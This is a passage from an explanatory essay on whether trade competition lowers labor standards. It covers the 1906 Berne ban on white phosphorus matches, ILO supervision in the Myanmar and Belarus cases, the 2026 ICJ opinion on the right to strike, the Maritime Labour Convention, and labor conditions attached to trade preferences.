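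But the five criticisms don't fully explain why the two teams disagree. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also relaxed their design choices one at a time. They still found no race to the bottom when they put the improvements back in, ignored export volumes, or gave every country equal exposure. A weak link appeared only when they went back to the ten broad categories, in one dataset, and in a version that left out each country's score from the year before.

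A more likely explanation is that the teams studied different kinds of competition. Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind governments competing for foreign investors, and gave most weight to large economies. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied countries that export similar goods, and they say their finding may not extend to competition for investment. Both findings could be right if governments relax enforcement to win a new factory but not to win an order for shirts. The evidence on exports is more relevant to clothing, because foreign brands mostly buy from factories they don't own.

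Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also acknowledge that they did not study competition from imports in a country's home market or the decisions of individual companies. Like Davies and Vadlamannati, they measured union rights but not wages, hours or safety. A government could leave its unions alone and still ignore unsafe factory buildings to keep export orders. They also didn't establish why export competition has so little effect. They suggest that some countries may respond to a rival's lower standards by moving into better products and treating workers better.

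### The test for regulatory chill

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also tested indirectly for regulatory chill and found no sign that countries improved their practices after their competitors did. The test assumes that unions and their allies are already pressing for better standards, that fear of competitors is what holds governments back, and that this fear eases when competitors improve.

In the shirt example, the fear would not ease after B made its buildings safe, because A would still gain by holding back. An observer who saw B improve and A do nothing would conclude that there was no chill, even though only competition was keeping A's buildings unsafe. The test can detect a chill only where standards are complements, so a negative result provides little information about countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

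### Exporters and their customers' laws

Trade with rich countries may also raise standards in the poor countries that sell to them. Political scientists call this the California effect. California set strict limits on car emissions, and because so many people there buy cars, manufacturers elsewhere redesigned their cars to meet the limits. After German carmakers made the change, they lobbied for strict limits in Germany and the rest of Europe.

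Labor rights are harder to check than a car's exhaust, because an inspector at the border can't tell from a shirt whether the person who sewed it was free to join a union. Greenhill and colleagues therefore expected importing countries to influence exporters' laws, which anyone can read, more than their practices. For each of 90 developing countries, they calculated the average labor rights score of the countries it sold to, weighted by the value of its exports to each. In 2002, for example, the Democratic Republic of Congo sent 68 percent of its exports to Belgium. Its customers' laws averaged 27.4 out of a possible 28.5 points, while its own scored 10.25.

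When the countries an exporter sold to had labor laws that scored one point better, its own laws scored 0.20 points better a year later and 0.29 points better after three years. The effect on labor practices was 0.13 points and appeared only after three years. It disappeared when Greenhill and colleagues controlled for shocks that affected all countries in a given year, but the effect on laws remained. A country's overall level of trade had no detectable effect.

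Importers might prefer to buy from countries that treat workers well, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Greenhill and colleagues replaced actual exports with the exports predicted from distance, the size of each economy, a common language and similar factors. The results hardly changed. Their main estimates rely heavily on differences between countries, though, and countries that sell to Europe differ from others in many ways. When they compared each country only with its own past, they got a statistically significant effect after dropping income and population from the model.

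The effect also depends on who the customers are. A developing country that sells more to places with weak labor rights would face less pressure to improve its own, and might even face pressure to weaken them. Labor rights scores fell slightly on average in both rich and developing countries over these years, so any help from customers was not enough to reverse the decline.

### Ratifying a convention

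In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, Peksen and Blanton (2017) examined seven core ILO conventions from 1981 to 2011 and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. They suggest that the conventions may undermine the rights they recognize.

Other studies, mainly about different questions, contain hints of the same pattern. In the 2011 draft by Davies and Vadlamannati, ratifying the two conventions on union rights was associated with a gain of 0.22 points for laws and a loss of 0.42 points for practices. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found that union rights in practice were about a quarter of a point lower on WorkR's five-level scale in countries that had ratified the convention on freedom of association. They found no reliable difference in Mosley's data.

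A correlation between ratification and worse treatment of workers doesn't show that ratifying harms them, because governments choose whether to ratify, and their reasons may also affect how they treat workers. Suppose a convention has no effect. Five governments that have begun to break up strikes ratify it to quiet their critics, and their scores drop from 3 to 2 as the crackdown continues. Five others don't ratify and stay at 3. Ratification then appears to have lowered scores by a point. A difference-in-differences comparison would produce the same error, because the two groups were already on different trends.

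The choice to ratify can also bias the result the other way. *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2014) starts from the theory that governments use the ILO to secure standards they already want while reducing the risk that competitors will undercut them. Such governments would probably have treated workers better even without ratifying, so ratification would look more effective than it was.

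Mosley and Uno found violations using reports by ILO experts, who examine how countries apply the conventions they have ratified. A country may therefore lose points after ratifying because the experts have started examining it. This could explain part of the loss in Davies and Vadlamannati's draft, but not any real increase in abuse by governments that treat ratification as a substitute for enforcement, which would be more worrying.

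### Conditions in trade agreements

Some trade agreements make trade conditional on respect for human rights, so a partner can enforce them, while others only mention human rights. Greenhill and colleagues recorded whether each developing country belonged to at least one agreement of the first kind, and whether it belonged to one of the second. Human rights conditions are broader than labor clauses, so comparing the two kinds of agreement is only a rough guide to what labor clauses achieve.

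Countries with enforceable conditions scored 0.86 points higher for their labor laws after one year and 0.94 points higher after two. After three years the estimate was similar but less certain. Greenhill and colleagues found no detectable improvement in these countries' labor practices. Countries with unenforceable conditions did not have better laws, and their practices scored 0.74 points lower after one year, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after two.

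Greenhill and colleagues suspect that governments with poor records prefer agreements nobody can enforce, because signing one makes them look concerned while committing them to little. The better result for enforceable agreements may also reflect which governments sign them, since those governments may already have decided to improve their laws regardless of the agreement.

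## How white phosphorus matches came to be banned

The ban on white phosphorus matches is the clearest early case of competing countries raising a labor standard together. Seven European governments agreed on it at Berne in 1906, thirteen years before the ILO was founded. The evidence comes from debates, statutes and a factory investigation, so it includes what ministers and manufacturers said they feared, which country scores leave out.

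### A poison that saved less than 5 percent

Manufacturers used white phosphorus in "strike anywhere" matches, which light on almost any rough surface. Workers breathed in its fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their fingers. After several years, some developed phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw". Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, describes how the gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone decayed, while pus drained through holes in the cheek. Surgeons often had to remove part or all of the jaw. Howard Fischer puts the death rate as high as 40 percent.

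Many Americans believed that their factories were free of the disease. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) includes the recollection of Alice Hamilton, who studied industrial poisons, that medical men had assured her of this because the factories were so clean. Then John Andrews showed her his records of more than 150 cases. His report for the US Bureau of Labor (1910) covered 15 of the country's 16 match factories, with 3,591 workers. About 65 percent of them, and 95 percent of the women, worked where the fumes could reach them. One modern factory had records of 40 cases, and 15 of those workers had lost one or both jaws. Such cases were easy to miss because people left as soon as they learned they had the disease, often without telling the friends who worked beside them, and those who stayed feared losing their jobs if they talked.

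A harmless substitute, sesquisulfide of phosphorus, also made a match that would strike anywhere. One American company had put thousands of boxes of these matches on sale a few years earlier. They worked well, but customers who didn't know the danger of white phosphorus saw no reason to pay more, and the company stopped selling them. Its president put the extra cost at less than 5 percent. A factory superintendent regretted losing a match "that a baby might suck and still not die". Andrews concluded that many manufacturers would gladly switch, but that competition was too strong for any to do it alone. They were in the same position as the two countries in the shirt example, where a safe shirt cost only 2 percent more.

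### Countries that acted alone

Some governments acted alone. Finland gave up on regulation and banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872, and Denmark did the same in 1874. According to the Bureau of Labor, neither had a case of phosphorus poisoning in the next 35 years. France followed in 1897. The French state had a monopoly on matches, so it had no competitors at home and paid for the poisoned workers itself. It found the substitute and adopted it quickly. Switzerland decided on a ban in 1898 and the Netherlands in 1901.

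Elsewhere, governments tried to make white phosphorus safer to use. They required ventilation, separate workrooms, dental inspections and mouthwash, and some limited how much phosphorus the paste could contain. These rules reduced poisoning but didn't end it, and their expense helped drive small manufacturers out of business. They also made a ban more attractive to the surviving firms, which could drop most of the precautions once they stopped using white phosphorus.

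Belgian manufacturers found the rules on white phosphorus so irksome that in 1895 they asked for a ban, to begin as soon as other countries did the same. This is unusually direct evidence of regulatory chill, because the manufacturers openly made their request conditional on other countries acting too.

Sweden did not permit white phosphorus matches at home but let its factories make them for export, including to the United States. This protected Swedish customers but not the workers who made the exports. Russia had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905. In 1906, only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus.

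### The convention of 26 September 1906

The International Association for Labour Legislation, a reformers' organization, sought a treaty because countries with a large export trade were finding it hard to give up poisonous white phosphorus. Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the treaty at Berne. Each government promised to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of matches containing white phosphorus on its territory (*Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne*, UK Treaty Series, 1909). Four of the seven had already banned white phosphorus.

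The ban on manufacture protected workers who made matches for export as well as for home use, so a country that signed could not copy Sweden, which still exported poisonous matches. The ban on imports protected manufacturers in their home market, whether or not the exporting country had signed. In other markets, a French match might still compete with a cheaper poisonous one from Sweden. But each country that joined closed another market to poisonous matches, which made staying out less profitable.

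Governments had little means of enforcing the treaty on one another. They agreed to exchange their laws and reports on how they applied them, but there were no international inspectors and no penalties. After five years any member could leave by giving a year's notice.

### Why Britain refused and then joined

Britain told its delegates not to sign, as the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed (Hansard, 1906). It was willing to join only if every other country that exported white phosphorus matches joined too. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Lytton called this an empty promise (Hansard, 1907). He said ministers had known that the United States could not join, because its Constitution kept the federal government from binding the states in this way. Earl Beauchamp replied for the government that special rules introduced in 1900 were working. There had been five cases in the first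 five years, two of them fatal. One man had died since, and he had probably caught the disease before the rules began.

By December 1908 the British government had changed its mind, although Sweden, Belgium, Japan and the United States were still outside the treaty. Beauchamp explained in Hansard (1908) that all the match manufacturers in Britain had offered to accept a ban if the government also stopped imports of white phosphorus matches. In 1907 Britain had imported about four million gross (576 million) boxes of matches other than safety matches, and he thought most of them probably contained white phosphorus.

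Gladstone told the House of Commons that the government had first planned stricter rules, but chose a ban partly because the rules would be a serious cost to the trade, according to Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*. Patents were an obstacle, because a ban could have handed the market to the two or three firms that owned the safe processes. Those firms agreed to share them for a nominal fee. As a safeguard, the *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908*, in the Irish Statute Book, allowed any manufacturer to ask the Board of Trade to order a patent owner to grant a license.

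The Earl of Ronaldshay was not convinced. He said that nine of the ten British factories that used white phosphorus had gone five years without a case, and he expected the manufacturers to form a trust and raise prices once the imports stopped. He had reason to be suspicious, since the manufacturers had asked for the import ban. But foreign firms could still sell safe matches in Britain, so they lost a cost advantage but not the whole market. Parliament passed the Act on 21 December, and Britain joined the convention a week later.

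### From seven members to Japan, India and China

The convention came into force on 1 January 1912 for six of the seven signatories. Italy ratified late and was not bound until 1915, according to *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Spain and South Africa had joined by then, and New Zealand had joined in 1911, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *International Convention for the Prohibition of the Use of White (Yellow) Phosphorous*.

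In 1919 the ILO's first conference, in Washington, recommended that all its members join the 1906 Berne Convention banning white phosphorus matches. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) counted 13 countries that had joined since, including India, Japan and China, and called the recommendation "a great fillip". It probably helped, but four of the new members, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Finland and Estonia, could not have joined as independent states before the war.

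| Country | What it did at home | Joined the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban in 1872 | 1921 |
| Denmark | Ban in 1874 | 1908 |
| Russia | Heavy tax from 1892 | Did not join |
| France | Ban in 1897 | 1908 |
| Switzerland | Ban in 1898 | 1908 |
| Netherlands | Ban in 1901 | 1908 |
| Britain | Special rules in 1900, ban from 1910 | 1908 |
| United States | Prohibitive tax from 1913 | Did not join |
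| Sweden | No sale at home, but manufacture for export | 1920 |
| Belgium | Strict rules | 1922 |

The dates when countries joined the international ban fit the idea that competition delayed reform. France, Switzerland and the Netherlands had already banned white phosphorus matches at home when they ratified it. Sweden, which made the matches for export, did not join until 1920. Belgium's manufacturers had been willing to accept a ban for 27 years before their government joined.

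### A tax in place of a ban

American reformers faced the same problem among the states. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, found that nearly everyone concerned supported abolition when the American Association for Labor Legislation began its campaign in 1909. But no state wanted to act first, for fear of driving its match industry to another state, and Congress had no power to regulate business within a state. Congress could tax, however, so an alliance of academic reformers and business leaders set out to tax the poisonous match out of existence, much as Russia had nearly done.

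The Diamond Match Company, which owned the American patent on the safe match, had offered in writing to let other manufacturers use the process on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large firms, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, said they would be glad to comply with a uniform law. President William Taft then publicly asked Diamond to give up the patent, and it did so on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History. Ward called this generous. Diamond did give up a possible monopoly more than a year before Congress acted, but it also stood to gain from a law that would stop rivals from undercutting it with a cheaper, poisonous match.

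In *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), the U.S. Congress set the tax at two cents per hundred matches. The tax would exceed a 5 percent saving from using white phosphorus unless a hundred matches cost at least 40 cents to make, and they cost far less. Manufacturers had to put a tax stamp on every package, and selling matches without one was punishable by prison.

Congress also staggered the dates. It banned imports of poisonous matches starting in January 1913, six months before the tax began, so foreign firms could not take over the market while American ones changed their process. The export ban began in 1914. The tax did not apply to manufacturers' sales until January 1915, which gave them time to clear their stock.

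Production of white phosphorus matches then ended. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) attributes this to the tax, the reformers' investigations and lobbying, and the safe substitute. But the tax applied only to matches, and by the 1920s doctors were finding phossy jaw among workers who made fireworks or prepared the phosphorus itself. The danger was small, since only three of the country's 57 fireworks manufacturers used white phosphorus.

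### The convention on women's night work

The Berne conference also produced a convention that barred women from industrial work at night. According to EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women*, it required eleven consecutive hours of rest, including the hours from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., in workplaces with more than ten workers. It made exceptions for family businesses, emergencies and materials that would spoil.

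Some of the reasons for banning night work for women concerned health, since many women went home from a night shift to a day of housework and child care. Others were moral, as middle-class feminists saw night work as a threat to family life and often likened it to prostitution. Some socialist feminists objected that equality meant having no special protection.

That objection has held up better than the convention's reasoning. Men also get tired after a night shift, yet the convention left them free to work at night and earn the wages. Such a rule now conflicts with the ILO's principle against discrimination. The match ban did not exclude anyone from a job because of who they were. The same workers could make the safe match without expensive new equipment, while a woman who needed night wages had no similar alternative.

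Even so, fourteen countries agreed to the night-work convention, twice as many as signed the one on matches. Several, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, already had such laws. During the First World War most European governments ignored their labor laws and night shifts became common again, but the ILO adopted a broader ban in 1919.

### The conditions behind the match ban

Four conditions appear to have made the ban possible.

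- **Visible harm.** A ruined jaw was hard to dismiss, and doctors could trace it to one substance. Even so, it took Andrews's visits to workers' homes to persuade Americans that the problem was still serious.
- **A cheap substitute.** The safe match cost less than 5 percent more, and patent owners in both Britain and the United States let their rivals make it.
- **Few large producers.** With 16 factories in the United States and ten in Britain that used the poison, a government could find out what every manufacturer would accept.
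- **A ban on imports.** British manufacturers made it a condition of their consent, and Congress brought it in before the tax.

One case can show that these conditions were enough together, at least in Britain and the United States, but not which of them mattered most, because they arrived together. Comparing countries helps a little. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus more than twenty years before France adopted the substitute, so a cheap strike-anywhere replacement was not essential everywhere. Belgium waited until 1922 even though its manufacturers were willing. The night-work convention attracted more signatures without a cheap substitute or any comparable way to check the goods, so these conditions don't explain why governments sign treaties in general.

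A ban on white phosphorus was also easier to check than a rule on building safety, because the poison stayed in the matches, where a chemist could find it. An unsafe building leaves no trace in the shirts made there. British inspectors could take samples from match factories, and Congress required foreign governments to certify that their matches were free of white phosphorus.

The import ban is also the condition that applies least well to clothing. British and American match manufacturers had large home markets, so their governments could remove much of the competitive pressure without waiting for every rival to agree. Bangladesh's factories sew mostly for foreign buyers, so they would gain almost nothing if Bangladesh banned imports of shirts made in unsafe buildings.

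## How the ILO supervises conventions without sanctions

The governments that signed the match treaty in 1906 exchanged reports, but no permanent body checked them. The peacemakers at Versailles created one in 1919 by founding the ILO. The ILO can question a government for years, appoint investigators and publish their findings, but it cannot fine a country or raise tariffs on its goods.

### From proposal to ratification

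Governments share control of the ILO with employers and unions. Each member country sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. Delegates vote individually. A Governing Body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members sets the Conference's agenda and oversees the supervision of conventions, according to the International Court of Justice's opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

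Making a convention takes years. In spring 2026 the Governing Body put ergonomics and manual handling on the Conference's agenda for 2029 and 2030, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). Delegates will discuss the subject in both years, and adopting a convention would require a two-thirds vote. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Each government must put an adopted text before its parliament or other lawmaking body, but it is free not to ratify.

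Unlike the match treaty, the ILO's conventions on factory work have no import ban, so a country loses no customers by staying out. A country that ratifies a convention on safe buildings can therefore still lose shirt orders to one that doesn't.

The 1998 declaration on core labor standards also covers members that haven't ratified the conventions. Those members have to report what they are doing to meet the standards and what obstacles they face. The declaration bars its use for protectionist purposes, so importing countries can't use it to justify tariffs. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association is more useful to unions. It has taken complaints against any member since the early 1950s, so unions can file them against the United States even though it has never ratified No. 87, the main convention on union rights.

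### A complaint about forced labor in Myanmar

Burma, now Myanmar, ratified the ILO's convention against forced labor in 1955. Its government then had to report regularly on how it applied the convention. The Committee of Experts, a panel that now has 20 independent members, reads such reports alongside information from unions and employers and publishes "observations" on serious problems. The experts objected for decades to colonial laws that let local officials in Burma order villagers to work. The government answered that officials no longer used those powers.

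A serious observation can lead to a hearing at the annual Conference. There, a committee of government, employer and worker delegates chooses some of the experts' cases and questions the governments concerned in public. The committee can embarrass a government but has no power to force it to act.

In 1996, 25 worker delegates to the International Labour Conference filed a formal complaint against Myanmar under Article 26 of the ILO's constitution. The Governing Body appointed a Commission of Inquiry, the ILO's most serious form of investigation. Myanmar's military rulers refused to let the three commissioners in, so they traveled to neighboring countries and heard from about 250 eyewitnesses in all. They reported in 1998 that forced labor was widespread and systematic. Soldiers made villagers carry army supplies, build camps, roads and railways, and grow crops. The commission told the government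 to change the law, stop the practice and punish those responsible.

If a government ignores such recommendations, Article 33 lets the Governing Body propose measures to the Conference, according to Just Style, a clothing trade publication. Article 33 doesn't list any measures, and the Conference first used it in June 2000. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure that these did not help the military continue using forced labor, and it let each of them decide what that meant.

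Sixteen governments, 13 of them Asian, voted against the measures, according to *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025), a statement from the regional trade union confederation ITUC-Asia Pacific. Myanmar was one of the 13. The others, including China, India and Japan, mostly argued that dialogue and technical help would work better than isolation. Economic pressure on Myanmar depended heavily on its neighbors, several of which had just voted against the measures.

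### What changed, and why

The measures were due to take effect on 30 November 2000. In late October the military government issued an order that made forced labor a crime. The timing is good evidence that the threat changed the written law.

The threat's effect on soldiers' behavior is harder to judge. The government let the ILO station a liaison officer in the country in 2002, and in 2007 agreed to let victims complain to that officer without being punished. Forced labor continued, especially where the army was fighting. In 2012 a new law replaced the colonial ones, and by 2013 the Conference had lifted all its measures.

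By then the generals had also handed power to a nominally civilian government, in 2011. It released political prisoners, legalized unions and wanted Western governments to lift their own sanctions, which had been imposed largely for other reasons. Ceasefires with some armed groups also reduced the army's need for porters. The new forced-labor law came twelve years after the ILO's measures but only one year after the change of government, so the political opening probably explains more of the improvement. The complaint procedure is easier to credit to the ILO, because it gave individual villagers and underage soldiers a new way to seek redress.

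Later events also support the political explanation. On 1 February 2021 the army seized power again, and within a few years investigators were reporting many of the same abuses. The UK government's *113th International Labour Conference UK statement on Myanmar* describes soldiers using civilians as porters, guides and human shields and making them build and maintain military camps.

### The second case against Myanmar

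This time the ILO went through the same stages faster. The Committee of Experts examined Myanmar in 2021, and the Conference committee took up the case in 2022. The ILO also stopped letting the military represent Myanmar and suspended technical and financial assistance, according to a chronology from the country's union alliance (Min Ni Kyaw, 2025, *Statement Welcoming the Decision of the 353rd Session of the Governing Body*). A new Commission of Inquiry reported in August 2023 that the military's measures had had "a disastrous impact on the exercise of basic civil liberties" (quoted in Fortify Rights, 2025, *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses*). It called for the release of all detained unionists and an end to the army's use of forced and child labor, according to IndustriALL (2025), a global federation of industrial unions.

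The military ignored it, and on 5 June 2025 the Conference adopted Article 33 measures by consensus. The resolution is more specific than the one from 2000. It asks governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the military and urges them to stop supplying it with weapons, jet fuel and money. It also asks states not to send human rights defenders back to Myanmar.

Myanmar's labor ministry called the decision politically biased and said it would "not impact employers, workers, or businesses", according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). A year later, the ministry's claim had some support on trade. The European Union still gave Myanmar's clothing a trade preference and bought 54 percent of the country's clothing exports, according to Singsit's *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over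 labour abuse* (2026). IndustriALL wants the preference withdrawn and brands to leave. About 450,000 people work in the country's garment factories for less than $100 a month, and many of them would presumably lose their jobs, the harm Zwolinski warns about. The unions that support withdrawal reply that exports earn foreign currency for the military, because exporters must convert it within 24 hours at a rate the state sets.

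In *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), the EU welcomed the military's release of three prominent unionists and labor rights defenders in October 2025 and of nine others in February 2026. The Commission of Inquiry had asked by name for the release of one of the first three. The army was holding elections in December and January and had reason to want recognition abroad, which may explain the releases as much as the resolution does. In June 2026 the EU told the Conference in *ILC114* (2026) that forced labor and forced recruitment continued. The ILO still had no guarantees that a mission could work safely in the country, and its new system for documenting abuses confidentially was not yet running.

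### Belarus and the limits of Article 33

The Conference has used Article 33 against only one other country, Belarus. Worker delegates filed a complaint in 2003, and a Commission of Inquiry found the next year that the government was interfering in unions and obstructing independent ones. The ILO spent most of the following two decades in dialogue with the government. In 2022 the authorities jailed union leaders and the courts dissolved the independent unions. The Conference then asked members in June 2023 to review their relations with Belarus, much as it had done with Myanmar.

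| | Myanmar: forced labor | Belarus: union rights | Myanmar: union rights and forced labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry reported | 1998 | 2004 | 2023 |
| Article 33 measures | 2000 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Years between them | 2 | 19 | 2 |

The ILO's patience with Belarus failed, and its faster action against Myanmar has not yet worked. Both governments saw independent unions as political opponents, so by giving way they could have lost power as well as money. These cases are therefore a poor test of whether the ILO can stop countries from competing through low labor standards. A government that neglects the safety of factory buildings to keep shirt orders has less at stake than a junta fighting a civil war, and it might respond to much milder pressure.

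The cases that reach Article 33 are the worst ones. If a government changes its law after the experts' first comment, nobody needs a Commission of Inquiry, and the experts record such changes every year. Looking only at Article 33 therefore understates the effect of supervision. Counting amended laws would overstate it, since some governments would have amended them anyway and others don't enforce them. The statistical link that Peksen and Blanton found between ratification and weaker rights doesn't settle how well supervision works either.

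### Does the convention protect strikes?

Supervision also depends on members agreeing about what a convention means. Convention No. 87 gives unions the right "to organise their administration and activities", but it doesn't mention strikes. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association treated strikes as an essential part of union rights, and the Committee of Experts later read the convention the same way. In 2012 the employers' group openly challenged that reading and the experts' authority to make it. *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* (Bogg, 2026) calls the result a full-blown constitutional crisis.

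The dispute mattered for competition between countries because a government can leave unions legal and still keep wages down by banning strikes. If Convention No. 87 didn't cover strikes, the ILO's committees could not have used it to object to such bans. Researchers would also have lost information, since Mosley and Uno's index relies partly on those committees' findings.

Talks inside the ILO failed for 11 years to resolve a dispute over the right to strike, according to the Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In November 2023 the Governing Body voted 33 to 21 to refer the dispute to the International Court of Justice, CEBRI's *O direito de greve* reports. It was the second time that anyone had referred a question about the meaning of an ILO convention to an international court. The first, in 1932, concerned women's night work.

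On 21 May 2026 the Court ruled by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. Under the convention, unions exist to defend workers' interests and may organize their own activities. The Court reasoned that a strike is such an activity and that the convention doesn't exclude it. Most parties to the convention had accepted the committees' reading, but some had objected, so the Court could not say that all of them agreed. It found further support in two UN human rights treaties that most of the same countries have joined. The records of the 1940s negotiations were inconclusive.

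Employers had argued that those records showed no intention to include strikes. Two of the dissenting judges thought the majority had gone too far, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. Peter Tomka said the convention protects how unions form and run themselves but not particular kinds of economic action. Xue Hanqin called the ruling human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation.

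The opinion isn't binding, and the Court declined to say who may strike, when or under what conditions. A government can therefore accept it and still argue that nurses or civil servants may not strike. Bogg thinks the opinion matters mainly because a ruling for the employers could have unsettled the law on strikes well beyond the ILO. He also notes that the Court gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's committees, which strengthens the experts' position in future disputes.

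Unions have begun to use the opinion in their own countries. The Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026) reports that a Philippine union coalition cited it when asking Congress to protect peaceful strikers from dismissal and lawsuits. The country's Supreme Court had just rejected a sugar company's claim for 64.76 million pesos from its workers' union over a 14-day strike. The coalition's president said that such lawsuits can discourage workers from striking even when the employer loses.

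### Unpaid American dues

The ILO also needs staff to read reports, visit countries and handle complaints. The United States is supposed to pay 22 percent of the ILO's budget but last paid in 2023. By the end of May 2026 it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), including its 2026 dues, according to The Straits Times' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues*. IndustriALL's *ILO faces unprecedented financial crisis* (2026) put the arrears of all member states in April at more than 260 million francs, about a third of the two-year budget. The United States owed more than 173 million of that. Its April figure is lower, apparently because it excludes the 2026 dues.

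By August, the ILO had already closed about 50 projects and laid off some 200 people. That month its director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, proposed cutting another 120 of its 1,670 jobs and freezing recruitment until December 2027, according to iProfesional's *La OIT prepara 120 despidos para ahorrar u$s22 millones y congela contrataciones*. Management has since approved the 120 cuts. The staff union says the savings plan could eliminate as many as 600 posts by the end of 2027, El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026) reports.

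The ILO has few ways to make a member pay its dues. In June 2026 it withdrew the appointment of an American, Sheng Li, as deputy head, a post that by custom goes to the largest contributor. In November the United States still had a seat on the Governing Body, which helps oversee the supervisory system, even though it had stopped paying for that system.

Nobody has yet measured how the cuts have affected supervision. Conventions remain in force without money, and governments still have to report on them, but the work that goes beyond reading reports is expensive. In March, while the ILO was looking for posts to cut, the EU stressed that the system for documenting abuses in Myanmar would need adequate resources.

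### Why ships are different

Shipping is the only industry in which the ILO has found a way to reach countries that don't ratify its conventions. A shipowner can avoid a strict country's labor law without moving anything, just by registering the ship in a country with laxer laws and flying its flag. For decades this made seafarers' conditions an obvious candidate for a race to the bottom.

The Maritime Labour Convention, which the Conference adopted in 2006 and came into force in 2013, lets countries that have ratified it enforce its rules on foreign ships in their ports. It sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, pay, food, medical care and rest, including at least ten hours of rest in any 24 or an equivalent limit on working hours. The country where a ship is registered must inspect it and, if it is a large ship on international voyages, certify it. When the ship calls at a port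 in another ratifying country, inspectors there may check the certificate and, if they have doubts, the ship itself. They can keep the ship in port if conditions are clearly dangerous or if breaches of the rules are serious or repeated.

Article V of the convention forbids members to treat ships from countries that haven't ratified it more favorably than ships from countries that have. A ship from a non-ratifying country carries no certificate under the convention, so it can expect a closer inspection. If an owner saves $100,000 a year on crew costs by registering a ship in such a country, and each day's delay costs $20,000, five days' detention cancels the year's saving. This gives the owner a reason to meet the convention's standards wherever the ship is registered, and governments gain less by offering lax standards.

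The system doesn't cover fishing vessels, and ports in countries that haven't ratified the convention don't have to apply it. An inspector who spends a few hours on board may not notice falsified records of rest hours. Detention records would show that inspectors were finding violations, but not how crews live in the months between ports.

Still, a ship is a workplace that comes into port, where an inspector can walk through the cabins and ask the crew when they were last paid. With imported goods such as shirts, the factory stays abroad, so a country that wants to use access to its market in the same way has to judge conditions thousands of miles away and decide how much trade to stop because of them.

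## What trade sanctions and labor disputes between states achieved

A government that can't inspect a foreign factory can still charge a higher tariff on its goods. Some governments tried for fifty years to make the threat of such tariffs part of world trade rules, and failed. They have instead attached labor conditions to the lower tariffs that rich countries grant to poor ones, and to trade agreements between particular countries.

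### The labor clause that world trade rules left out

The first attempt was the Havana Charter of 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization. Its members were to recognize that unfair labor conditions, particularly in production for export, create difficulties in international trade. They were also to take whatever steps were feasible to end those conditions at home. The US Congress never approved the charter, and the organization was never created. A provisional tariff agreement survived and later became part of the WTO's rules. Its only labor provision is an exception that lets countries keep out goods made by prisoners.

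The United States and several European governments raised the subject again when WTO ministers met in Singapore in 1996, but many developing countries opposed them. In the resulting declaration, described in Nissen's *Not That Assertive* (2022), ministers passed labor standards to the ILO and agreed that nobody should use them for protectionism or question any country's comparative advantage, which for poor countries mostly meant cheap labor. At the next attempt, in Seattle in 1999, President Bill Clinton told a local newspaper that he eventually wanted sanctions behind core labor standards, which confirmed the suspicions of delegates from developing countries. The talks collapsed, though disputes over farm trade would have made agreement difficult anyway. EU governments had also committed themselves that year to "firm opposition" to sanctions over labor.

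The developing countries' objection makes sense in the shirt example. If country B saves 10 cents a shirt by leaving its buildings unsafe, a 10-cent tariff would cancel the advantage. But a tariff of 12 percent on a $5.00 shirt is 60 cents, and the other 50 cents would protect shirtmakers in the importing country. Those shirtmakers would also lobby the government that decides whether B has broken the rules. Exporters had no assurance that a penalty would stop at 10 cents, or that it would end once the buildings were safe. The objection applies more to open-ended penalties than to standards, and the adjustable tariff that Bagwell and his colleagues proposed would partly answer it. Nissen notes that several developing countries have supported a world labor clause more recently.

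### How a preference becomes leverage

Governments didn't need the WTO's agreement to put labor conditions on trade preferences, because importing countries grant preferences voluntarily. The American program, the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), let in thousands of products from 119 developing countries duty-free, according to *Renewing GSP, Extending AGOA Urged at Senate Hearing*, a report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

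Under the 1984 amendment, a country qualifies for the trade preference only if it is "taking steps" to give workers internationally recognized rights. These include the right to organize, freedom from forced labor, and acceptable wages, hours and safety. Because the amendment requires only progress, a country with terrible conditions can keep its preference by improving them a little.

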